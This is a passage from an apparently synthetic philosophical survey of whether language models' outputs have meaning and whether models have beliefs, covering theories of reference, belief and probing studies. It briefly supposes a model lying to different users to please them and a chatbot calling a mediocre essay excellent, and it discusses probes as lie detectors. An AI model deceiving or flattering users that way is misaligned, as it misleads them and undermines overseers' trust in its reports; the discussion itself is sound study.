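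Lederman and Mahowald consider whether people's intentions could explain how the new name refers. They argue that human feedback during training can't be the whole explanation, because models without it would probably do the task well enough. Appealing to the designers' intentions runs into the problem of the two teams. The user might intend the name to refer to whoever best fits the facts, but Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process happened to produce the same prompt, with no user behind it.

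The remaining option is Cappelen and Dever's proposal that what readers could come to know from a text helps determine what it means. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option for anyone who thinks models have no intentions, but they doubt that it can be right as it stands. If a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak sounded like the word "rain", people could learn about the weather from the croak, but it wouldn't be a word.

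If models have beliefs and intentions, they can introduce names as people do, by intending to refer to someone with them, and there is no puzzle. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that models do have beliefs and intentions, at least on interpretationism, the view that something has these states if attributing them to it helps explain its behavior. They also have some sympathy for the view that most outputs are meaningful but "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to anyone.

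The explanation in terms of the user's intention seems better than they allow. In the actual conversation, a user had set up a sort of guessing game, and it isn't obvious that a name would refer to anyone if the prompt were an accident. But the user's intention may not settle who the name refers to, since several of the facts also fit Robespierre's ally Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day.

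Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory suggests another explanation, which Lederman and Mahowald don't discuss. If training has given the model an internal state that tracks Robespierre, and this state caused it to produce the name "Marion Starlight" and the facts about her, then the name could refer to Robespierre through that state. The state would be close to an implicit intention in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's sense. Researchers could look for it by replacing the model's internal pattern for Robespierre with its pattern for Danton, as Anthropic did with France and China, and checking whether the facts change to fit Danton.

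The table shows what each account requires of a model and whether it could explain a new name.

| Account | What the model needs | Could it explain "Marion Starlight"? |
|---|---|---|
| Word history alone | Training text whose words trace back to things | No, the name has no history of use for Robespierre |
| Koch | A design that makes it continue earlier uses | Not by itself, as there is no earlier use to continue |
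| Green | Sensitivity to grammar | No, the name has no conventional reference |
| Designers' intentions | Designers who succeed in making it produce true, relevant sentences | Perhaps, if their intention is general enough |
| Grindrod, using Evans | Stored information that people associate with the name | No, people don't yet associate any with it |
| Grindrod, using Millikan | Sensitivity to why people used a word where they did | No, nobody had used the name for him |
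| *The Vector Grounding Problem* | Internal states that training selected for tracking things | Perhaps, if such a state caused the name |

### What the history of a word leaves open

New names are rare in ordinary outputs. If any of the accounts based on history succeeds, "Madrid" in an output normally refers to Madrid and "water" to water. That would answer the octopus argument and the Madrid–Lisbon swap, but not Kripke's sceptic, because the history of "plus" contains only finitely many sums.

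Inheriting reference from human use also wouldn't settle what "green" contributes on a particular occasion. People have used the word in ways that would suit the photographer and in ways that would suit the botanist, and a chatbot that inherits the word inherits both uses. Past use gives "ready" a standing meaning but can't determine what this particular essay is ready for. The same is true when a person uses these words, except that she usually also has a purpose of her own.

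The philosopher Green recognises this, giving the example "The metal is not warm enough", which could be about keeping a plate of food warm or about ironworking. He doesn't expect a model to settle which is meant, because that would mean attributing goals to it, but he thinks it may often be enough that the people talking to it can do so. This works well when a user has just asked about forging a blade, but less well when someone copies the sentence into a document for readers with other purposes.

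The word "that" is also difficult. Grindrod points out that theories that explain its reference without the speaker's intentions usually appeal to pointing, stress or what is visible nearby, and a chatbot has little access to any of these. He is attracted to Michaelson and Ethan Nowak's proposal that "that" can have more than one referent at once, such as one the speaker intended and another her gesture indicated. A chatbot's "that" could then have a public referent without an intended one. But when ChatGPT thanked Guinzburg "for sharing that", there was no gesture, and both the link and the essay were available as public referents.

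Even kind terms, such as "water", can refer to different things on different occasions. Ostertag quotes the philosopher of chemistry Michael Weisberg on a chemist who asks for more warm water to keep a reaction at the right temperature. She wants mostly H₂O, with roughly the usual mix of isotopes (heavier and lighter versions of the same atoms). If she were running an experiment very sensitive to isotopes, her colleagues would understand the same request differently. So a laboratory assistant program's output "The flask contains water" could be true for the purposes of the warm bath but false for those of the experiment, and the history of the word "water" includes requests of both kinds.

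## What different theories of belief say about language models

Even if the laboratory assistant program's output "The flask contains water" expresses one definite proposition, the program may not believe it. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise separate whether a model's outputs have meaning from whether the model has beliefs.

Containing the right information isn't enough for belief. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, without the snow knowing anything about them. Philosophers disagree about what else belief requires, and only some of their answers make belief depend on the content of outputs.

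### An internal state with the right role

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a system believes that p if it has an internal state that represents p and plays the role of a belief. To believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain, a model would need a state with that content and would have to use it in answering questions, drawing conclusions and deciding what to do. The state needn't always be active. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network would store standing beliefs in its weights and that its current judgements would be patterns of activity.

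Goldstein and Levinstein think models do well on the first half of this condition. They survey theories on which a state represents something because it carries information about that thing, affects behaviour, takes part in sensible reasoning, mirrors the thing's structure, or exists because some process selected it for tracking the thing. Relying largely on probing research, they argue that models meet all five criteria.

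The role is harder to establish because, as Chalmers notes, a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or might have one as its goal. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* says the usual way to tell these apart is to compare what a state does with what beliefs, desires and intentions typically do. The paper argues that tools for looking inside a model can't do this reliably without evidence about behaviour.

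One experiment that Chalmers discusses illustrates the difficulty. Researchers altered a middle layer of GPT-J, an older open model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as one would expect if its belief had changed. But it didn't complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would normally make the connection in both directions.

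Representationalism places the content of a belief in an internal state, so a model could believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain even if its sentences had no determinate content. The underdetermination arguments then apply to the state instead. Chalmers observes that theories based on the information a state carries work well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition, and that theories based on how a system uses a state often leave several interpretations open. The state behind a model's "plus" could therefore fit both addition and quus.

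### Dispositions and belief with an asterisk

Dispositionalists judge what a system believes by what it would do, whatever is going on inside it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Robert Stalnaker's version. On his version, roughly, someone believes that p if she tends to act in ways that would get her what she wants if p and her other beliefs were true. If a travel program has the goal of getting a customer to the Spanish capital and books her a flight to Madrid, it acts as this account says someone who believes Madrid is the capital of Spain would.

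In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel adds dispositions to think and feel. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair. Schwitzgebel holds that the belief consists entirely of these dispositions, however the person's brain works. If we said that people with one kind of brain "believe" and people with another merely "schmelieve", we would soon want a word for what the two groups had in common, because that is what we care about when we ask what somebody thinks.

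Since feelings are part of this pattern, a system without any conscious experience would be an in-between case at best. Schwitzgebel therefore defines "belief*", which leaves experience out. A language model has a belief* that p if, roughly:

- it consistently outputs p, or text with similar content, when someone asks about p;
- it often outputs p when p is relevant to something else it is writing;
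- it rarely outputs denials of p, or text that we would read as admitting ignorance of p if a human had written it;
- it commonly outputs, or gets ready to output, what plainly follows from p and its other beliefs*, if this matters to what it is writing;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it encounters evidence against p.

In early 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that models probably met these conditions for common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but that they didn't meet them in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed the elements and concluded that it was cobalt. ChatGPT's answers sometimes favored waffles over eggs and sometimes the reverse. He expected this to change quickly, and models have since become much more reliable, so they presumably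 have more beliefs* now.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief requires consciousness. They say that if advanced aliens visited us, we could know that the aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. This seems to match how people use the word "belief". Schwitzgebel himself expects people to drop the asterisk eventually, because it is hard to pronounce and they will constantly want to say what their robots "know".

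His conditions mention the content of outputs, but they need not presuppose that outputs have any. The third condition concerns only how we would read a text if a human had written it, and the others could be rephrased in the same way. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye could then grant that a model has beliefs*, with the meanings that readers supply standing in for real content. We can sometimes tell what a robot "thinks" without interpreting anything it says. For example, if someone secretly moves the pills and a nursing robot rolls to the drawer where it left them yesterday, we can tell that it "thinks" they are still there.

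### From a bare model to a robot

A language model on its own is very different from a robot that uses one to look for pills. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, once wrote that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Many readers took him to mean that chatbots can't have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that his point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, not about what models really are.

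On its own, a language model only assigns probabilities to next tokens, and Shanahan finds it misleading to attribute beliefs to something so passive. A chatbot built on the model is less passive, and he is happy to say that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of" because this is easier than talking about weights and strings. He still wouldn't use "belief" in its full sense for a chatbot that handles only text, because it can't, for example, go and look whether a nearby pot is full of water. For Shanahan, the word originally applies to creatures that find things out in this way and change what they say and do as a result.

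He thinks less caution is needed as developers add images, web search, the ability to run code, and finally a body. Many chatbots now have all of these except the body, so his reservations apply less to them than to a text-only system. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar distinction, asking mainly about the model when they discuss representation and about the chatbot when they discuss action.

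### Does interpretationism attribute too much?

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. Daniel Dennett holds that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent. His view is close to Stalnaker's but puts more emphasis on how an interpreter could understand the system.

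Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply interpretationism to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with stored memories, goals and a procedure for planning. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent began with the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party. It invited all the residents and asked what activities they would like. Without the goal, it would be hard to see how these conversations were related. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that, according to all viable interpretationist theories and all viable forms of dispositionalism that leave out conscious experience, such agents have beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald's argument from new names such as "Marion Starlight" also relies on interpretationism.

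Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious and leave open whether coding agents have beliefs and desires. These agents split a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs about the code and a desire to do what the user asked. However, the user sets the goal, the agent may start each session with no memory of the last, and training may have left it with a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of aims. The user's role in setting the goal seems a weak reason for doubt, since employees get many of their goals from other people. A patchwork of tendencies would be a more serious problem, because interpretationism requires beliefs and desires that fit together.

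Critics object that the theory attributes minds to too many things. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, notes that we could explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying that it wants to survey the apartment for dust. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, makes a similar point about ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that could seem to want to know more about the person typing. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett replies that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermometer fails this test because its construction explains everything it does. A coding agent probably passes, since we could learn very little from a list of its weights about which file it will edit next.

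DeVita also objects that a useful story about beliefs may still be inaccurate. Interpretationists would deny that there are any further facts about belief for the story to misdescribe, so this objection mostly restates the disagreement. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers tries to avoid this disagreement by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if we can interpret it as having beliefs, whether or not it really has them. DeVita calls the resulting explanations hollow. We could still use them to predict what a chatbot will do, but not to settle whether its outputs express beliefs in the ordinary sense.

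### When the answer shifts with the prompt

If slightly rewording a question changes a model's answer, it is hard to say what the model believes. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies.

One view is that each conversation creates a separate agent. A chatbot's moves in a chess game make sense as attempts to win, but they have no connection to the poem it wrote for the same user yesterday. Chalmers also thinks that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation, not to the model or the hardware. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss a difficulty that the philosopher Jonathan Birch has raised for views like this. Several models may process one conversation, and Birch argues that no single, continuous mind could then correspond to it.

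The other reply is that a model might have stable beliefs but lie about them, telling different people different things to serve a stable aim such as pleasing the user. This is possible, but it needs independent support, because if any answer can count as a lie, no answer is evidence about what the model believes.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how well models' answers fit together. They used 500 cases from each of three areas, including patients who might have kidney disease and players who might secretly be the werewolf in a party game. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For each decision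 they used the formula:

log-odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z)

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The researchers estimated α and β separately for each prompt and required β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always made "yes" more likely. They then inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

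The researchers also described the same choice in three ways. A model might be told to act if the probability is above one third, told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points or loses one. In each version, it does best on average by acting when the probability is above one third. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was described as a bet, but the strongest showed hardly any such effect. Instability is therefore a weaker objection to the best current models than to earlier ones, at least for one-off decisions like these. The study didn't test whether a model's answers stay consistent over a long conversation.

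Some evidence also supports treating conversations separately. The researchers had two less capable models reason about each case before giving a probability, and sampled several lines of reasoning per case. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which line of reasoning preceded the answer. Some of what these models "believed" was therefore specific to one conversation, though answers from one line of reasoning usually still helped to predict answers from another.

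### Aiming at truth

Consistency might not be enough for belief. Hofweber and colleagues grant that models have internal states that represent the world, but they ask whether any of these states are beliefs. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant isn't making a mistake, but someone who falsely believes it is, even if the belief gives him confidence in the kitchen. On this view, a state is a belief only if truth is the standard by which it is correct or defective.

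Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a base model, trained only to predict text, probably has no beliefs. Its internal states are supposed to help it predict the next token. They may do this by representing the world accurately, but an inaccurate representation would not be a fault if it predicted the text better. For example, if most of the training text repeats the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a state that leads the model to repeat the myth is working as it should.

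Goldstein and Levinstein answer the general objection that language models only predict the next word. They reply that representing the world can help a model predict text, as some grasp of physics helps in predicting a physics textbook. This is a good answer to those who say that models represent nothing, but Hofweber and colleagues have already allowed for it. They argue that truth would matter for a base model only as far as it helped with prediction.

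Hofweber and colleagues think chatbots may be different. Human feedback can reward truthful answers, and truth can then become part of what a model's internal states are for. Connecting a model to a camera or training it on text chosen for its accuracy could have a similar effect. They acknowledge the problem that human judges reward what they believe to be true, and they haven't worked out exactly what is required. Feedback also rewards concise or pleasant answers, and Hofweber and colleagues don't say how large a part truth has to play.

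People shouldn't believe both that Paris is in France and that it isn't, because the world they are trying to represent contains no contradictions. A base model learns from the internet, which contains many contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues therefore think that norms of coherence apply to a model only if its states already aim at truth.

They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something:

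credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Both probabilities are for the model's reply to "Is it the case that p?" Assent includes "yes" and "indeed", and dissent includes "no" and "never". If the model gives assent a probability of 0.6, dissent 0.2 and evasive replies the remaining 0.2, its credence in p is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. To be coherent, the model should then have a credence of 0.25 that p is false. But a chatbot that tends to agree might score 0.75 both when asked whether p is true and when asked whether p is false, and the formula would then measure its tendency to agree as much as its belief.

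This measure requires very little of the output's content, because the proposition comes from the question, which a person wrote. If Sita asks whether a bat is stuck in the window and means the animal, the reply "yes" only has to count as agreeing with her. The wider theory requires models to have internal states with content, and Hofweber and colleagues simply assume that they do.

### Starting from what ChatGPT does

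Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, begin with ordinary observations rather than a theory of belief. One such observation is that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They then use the connections between mental capacities to argue that if ChatGPT understands and answers questions, it also has beliefs, desires and the rest of a mind.

Much of their case consists of arguments against sceptics. Some critics describe how a chatbot works and conclude that it is "just" autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever reply that a hundred-dollar bill is woven linen and cotton but is still valuable. Other critics point to mistakes. The reply is that children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. Both are good replies to these critics, but the second doesn't answer Schwitzgebel. He argues that on some topics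 a model's answers form no pattern stable enough to be a belief, not that bad answers show it has no mind. One could say the same of a child who prefers waffles one minute and eggs the next.

The weak point is the initial observation that ChatGPT answered the question, which already assumes that its output says something about Paris. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the user supplied that meaning. On their account, a chatbot will seem to answer questions whether or not it does, so how things look to users can't decide between them and Cappelen and Dever. Cappelen and Dever accuse some sceptics of begging the question too, because anyone who claims that text prediction explains everything a chatbot does has already assumed that understanding isn't one of the things it does. The two sides seem about even on this point.

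### Solving for belief and meaning together

Interpretationists face the same problem in a more general form. They take a model's output "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as evidence that the model believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but it is good evidence only if the sentence has its usual meaning. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the sentence's meaning depends on the model's implicit beliefs and intentions. It seems that we must already know the model's beliefs to interpret the sentences we use as evidence for them.

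The philosopher Donald Davidson described this problem for human speakers. He wrote that someone interpreting an unknown language from scratch must "somehow deliver simultaneously a theory of belief and a theory of meaning". The interpreter assumes that the speaker is largely rational and mostly right, and looks for the combination of beliefs, desires and meanings that best fits everything the speaker does. David Lewis described the same task for an imaginary man called Karl. According to Chalmers, the main difference is that Davidson's interpreter may use only the speaker's behaviour, whereas Lewis's may use every physical fact about the speaker.

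This is no more circular than solving several equations for several unknowns. Suppose a user shows a chatbot his essay and the output is "Your essay is excellent". At least three assignments fit:

| What "excellent" means | What the chatbot believes | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | The essay is excellent | To inform the user |
| Excellent | The essay is mediocre | To please the user |
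| Acceptable | The essay is mediocre but acceptable | To inform the user |

We can tell these assignments apart only by comparing several outputs. If the chatbot calls the same essay mediocre when the user says a rival wrote it, the second assignment looks best. If it calls every passable essay excellent, whoever wrote it, and uses a different word for the really good ones, the third looks best. So interpretationists don't have to know what outputs mean before they start, but they do need enough behaviour to rule out the alternatives, which is another reason instability matters to them.

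Some alternative interpretations will fit any amount of behaviour. In Smolin and Wilder's study, for example, the formula predicts the same decisions if we replace every z with 1 − z and change the sign of every β. The model's beliefs and the meanings of its numerical estimates would then be the opposite of what they appear to be. The researchers exclude this interpretation by requiring β to be positive and by taking a high number to indicate a high probability. That is obviously reasonable, but it assumes that the outputs have roughly their ordinary meaning. Externalists can justify this assumption by pointing to how people have always used the words, but an interpreter who has only the model's behaviour can't justify it.

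Davidson wasn't troubled by surplus interpretations of this sort. He compared choosing between them to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison works well for the Madrid–Lisbon swap, which doesn't change the possible worlds in which the model's belief is true.

It works less well for "green". Suppose a chatbot outputs "The leaves are green" about the painted maple. It might mean that the leaves are green on the surface, and believe that. Or it might mean that they are naturally green, and believe that falsely. These beliefs are true in different possible worlds. If the chatbot has also said that the leaves are russet under the paint, we can reject the second interpretation because it would make the chatbot irrational. But if nothing the chatbot has said or would say favours either interpretation, a Davidsonian has to conclude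 that there is no fact about which of the two it believes. The belief is then exactly as indeterminate as the sentence, and can't be used to settle what the sentence means.

Anyone who follows Lewis can look inside the chatbot for a state that responds to the surface colour and not to the natural one. Nobody could have done this with Karl, because nobody has complete knowledge of a person's brain. Chalmers points out that researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of a network's weights and activity. They don't yet have an agreed theory of which beliefs go with which weights.

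## Tests for beliefs in internal states and behaviour

Researchers who look for beliefs inside a language model usually start by training a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. If the probe can distinguish true sentences from false ones using these alone, the activations contain information about which sentences are true. Researchers need more tests to show that this information works as a belief, and others to show which proposition the belief is about.

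### How to build a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) describe the procedure in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Experimenters collect sentences and label the true ones 1 ("Tripoli is a city in Libya") and the false ones 0 ("The hyena has a freshwater habitat"). They run each sentence through the model and record the vector for its last word at one layer, usually a late one. They use the last word because the earlier vectors can't reflect the whole sentence.

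The probe receives the vector but not the sentence. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes:

output = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the activation vector, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ turns a large positive total into a number close to 1 and a large negative total into a number close to 0. Training adjusts w and b to bring the outputs as close as possible to the labels. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the further a sentence's vector lies in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the sentence being true.

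The experimenters then test the probe on new sentences, preferably about a different topic. A probe that works only on sentences about cities may be detecting something specific to cities rather than truth.

### What happened when experimenters added "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used this method with small neural networks as probes. They used 6,084 sentences on six topics, including animals, companies and chemical elements, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, an open model from Meta with 60 layers, and added sentences about capitals. Their best probes were right about 69% to 97% of the time, depending on the topic and layer. The probes scored highest on the sentences about capitals, which overlapped a good deal with those about cities.

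Hardly any of these sentences contained a negation, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote some that did, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes again. The table shows the results for scientific facts.

| Layer | Original sentences | Negated sentences, no negations in training | Negated sentences, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
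| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The training data for the probes in the last column included 550 negated sentences about companies and the original version of every test sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in slightly different ones.

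A score of 37% is odd, because a probe that found nothing relevant should score about 50%. Later research suggests an explanation. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, by the philosophers Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede, describes a finding by Bürger and colleagues that models encode truth along two directions. One is the same for all sentences, and the other depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Suppose that being true moves a sentence's vector 1 step forwards along the general direction and 1.5 steps along the other, forwards if the sentence is affirmative and backwards if it is negated. Training a probe only on affirmative sentences doesn't separate the two directions, so the probe adds them. It gives a true affirmative sentence a score of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and correctly classifies it as true, but it gives a true negated sentence a score of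 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and classifies it as false. If this is what happened, the activations did contain the right information about negated sentences, but the probe read them along the wrong direction.

### Probing without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It uses pairs of sentences such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If p⁺ is the probe's output for the first and p⁻ its output for the second, training minimises:

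(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + (min(p⁺, p⁻))²

The first part penalises outputs that don't add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second part penalises outputs near 0.5, since otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for everything. Because of this second penalty, the outputs don't measure how confident the model is. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.16, whereas 0.99 and 0.01 incur only 0.0001, so training pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1 even if the model is unsure.

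Using CCS, Burns and colleagues often classified more than 80% of sentences correctly. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences, they got between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of the affirmative sentences were true. The probe had learned to detect "not", which satisfies the CCS formula almost perfectly. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal have since developed a version of CCS that checks whether a model's representations stay consistent when a statement is reversed (*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*).

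Levinstein and Herrmann expected that someone would find a way to disguise the "not", but they had a more general objection. For any property P, the probability that a sentence is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, is 1. So "true and commonly believed" meets the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 just as well as "true" does. Labels are of limited help, because experimenters can label only sentences whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are also in textbooks, easy to check online and socially acceptable to say. Experimenters can use popular myths to separate truth from common belief, but it is hard to rule out every such property using only sentences they can label with confidence.

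Levinstein and Herrmann also gave an example to show that accurate information isn't necessarily belief. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of his uncle, who is always wrong. His forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on what his uncle says, but they aren't his uncle's opinions, and his uncle doesn't invest according to them. Likewise, a probe might extract information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that there was still no lie detector for language models, but they left open whether models have beliefs, which they considered a largely empirical question.

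### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, then proposed four criteria that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. The table gives a test for each, based on their examples.

| Criterion | What it requires | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | Compare the probe's verdicts with well-established facts |
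| Coherence | Verdicts on related sentences fit together, and rewording doesn't change them | Check that "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" get opposite verdicts |
| Uniformity | The same state, read in the same way, works for different subjects | Train a probe on sentences about cities and test it on sentences about plants |
| Use | The model relies on the state in producing its output, as one would rely on a belief | Alter the state and see whether the output changes appropriately |

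The accuracy criterion resembles Davidson's assumption that a speaker is mostly right. It applies only to suitable questions. Questions about monetary policy, for example, would be a poor test of a stranger's grasp of a language. We can test coherence even on questions nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd. A coherent model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

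Uniformity is the criterion with the least precedent in traditional theories of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include it partly for convenience, because researchers would have little use for a state they had to find again for every subject. A model that tracked truth differently in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. Wanting a convenient measure is reasonable, but a model's failure to meet this criterion would be only weak evidence that it lacks beliefs.

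To illustrate the use condition, they imagine a model that has to advise someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and that recommends the umbrella. Researchers then find the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push it towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was relying on what it represented about umbrellas. This test is more demanding than checking whether the same sort of change makes a model answer "false" when asked if a statement is true, because a state could control that answer without influencing advice about umbrellas.

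*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports a test of use that involves more than answering "true" or "false". The researchers studied when a model retracts a wrong answer it has just given. It did so only when its internal state represented the answer as incorrect. Pushing that state towards "incorrect" made the model more likely to recheck the answer and retract it. This looks quite like the role of a belief. However, the state often didn't match the knowledge the model seemed to have when asked separate factual questions, so the model may have had one "belief" about an answer while giving it and another when asked afresh.

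### Truth in attention heads

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. The heads in the title are attention heads, which draw information from other words and add it to the residual stream, the running vector for a word that passes from layer to layer. Mendozza and Søgaard trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single heads. A probe on the stream reads everything that has accumulated up to that layer, so a successful probe on a single head locates the information more precisely.

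Large models did well on accuracy. For use, Mendozza and Søgaard steered the models, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations:

new activation = a + s × w

A positive s pushes the model towards representing a sentence as true, and a negative s towards representing it as false. Steering reliably changed the models' subsequent behaviour. On uniformity, probes trained on varied data found directions for truth that stayed consistent across subjects. Coherence, measured by transferring probes between data sets and by using calibrated probes, was only moderate. If a calibrated probe outputs 0.8 for many sentences, about 80% of them are true. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads.

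Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes to propositions on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, on which a state need only do a few of the main things beliefs do. Their evidence is much better than that from the 2023 probes, especially because it includes steering. Their result on uniformity is a little weaker than it sounds, because a probe trained on many subjects can find a direction that suits them all. If a probe trained only on cities also worked on plants, that would show that the model itself marks truth the same way for both.

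The moderate result on coherence matters more for the question of content. People who believe a proposition normally accept it in different words and reject its negation. If a model's verdict depends partly on the wording, its attitude is partly to the sentence rather than to the proposition it expresses. Herrmann and Levinstein think all four criteria come in degrees, and they note that people aren't perfectly coherent either. So moderate coherence doesn't rule out belief, but it makes it harder to say exactly what the model believes.

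### A log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers has a more ambitious project, which he calls propositional interpretability. It aims to explain what an AI system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting or supposing something. He argues that finding out which concepts are active isn't enough, because the concepts of killing and of human beings might be active both in a system that aimed to kill humans and in one that aimed not to.

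Ideally, researchers would have a "thought log" that recorded all of a system's important attitudes as they changed. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers expects developing such logs to take decades. Truth probes fall well short of this because researchers have to choose a proposition before testing for it, so they will miss any thought they didn't expect.

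He describes a partial solution by Feng and colleagues. One probe finds the names in a text, another finds the countries, and a third identifies which name the model has linked to which country. Together they can indicate that the model represents Greg as living in Italy, even if nobody had thought to test for that combination. The method works only for a small set of names and relations, but it recovers something with the structure of a proposition rather than just a list of concepts.

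If externalism is right, even a perfect record of a network's activations won't show whether its beliefs about "water" are about H₂O or XYZ. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter the relevant facts about the system's environment. Alternatively, the log could record only "narrow content", which depends on the system's internal states alone. An entry might then refer to the clear liquid found around here without specifying which chemical it is. Narrow content would often be enough to predict what a system will do.

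### Whether there are propositions to find

*Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that current models don't represent propositions, and that this is the main reason they make things up. The paper defines a proposition by its function, as a separate unit that can combine with others and has a definite truth value (or a probability of being true). One must also be able to find and change the unit without changing the rest, and something must link it to a fact that one can check. According to the paper, models represent meaning at the level of tokens, and nothing in them meets this definition.

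Some of the evidence comes from attempts to correct models. In one experiment, researchers changed a model that gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia" so that it answered "Windhoek". Afterwards the model was less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. If every fact had its own place in the network, correcting one shouldn't have affected another. The paper argues that Chalmers is wrong to start with concepts and try to build propositions out of them, and proposes that developers represent simple propositions directly in a model's basic vectors.

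The Namibia example shows that this model didn't store facts separately, as a database does. But the requirement that each proposition can be changed on its own is very demanding. Human memory probably doesn't meet it either, and we don't conclude that people have no beliefs. Fabrication also doesn't show that a model has no representation of truth, because the model might have one and fail to use it. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, models sometimes gave an answer that their internal state represented as incorrect. The objection is better as an explanation of why models are unreliable than as a proof that they have no beliefs.

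### Belief or acceptance

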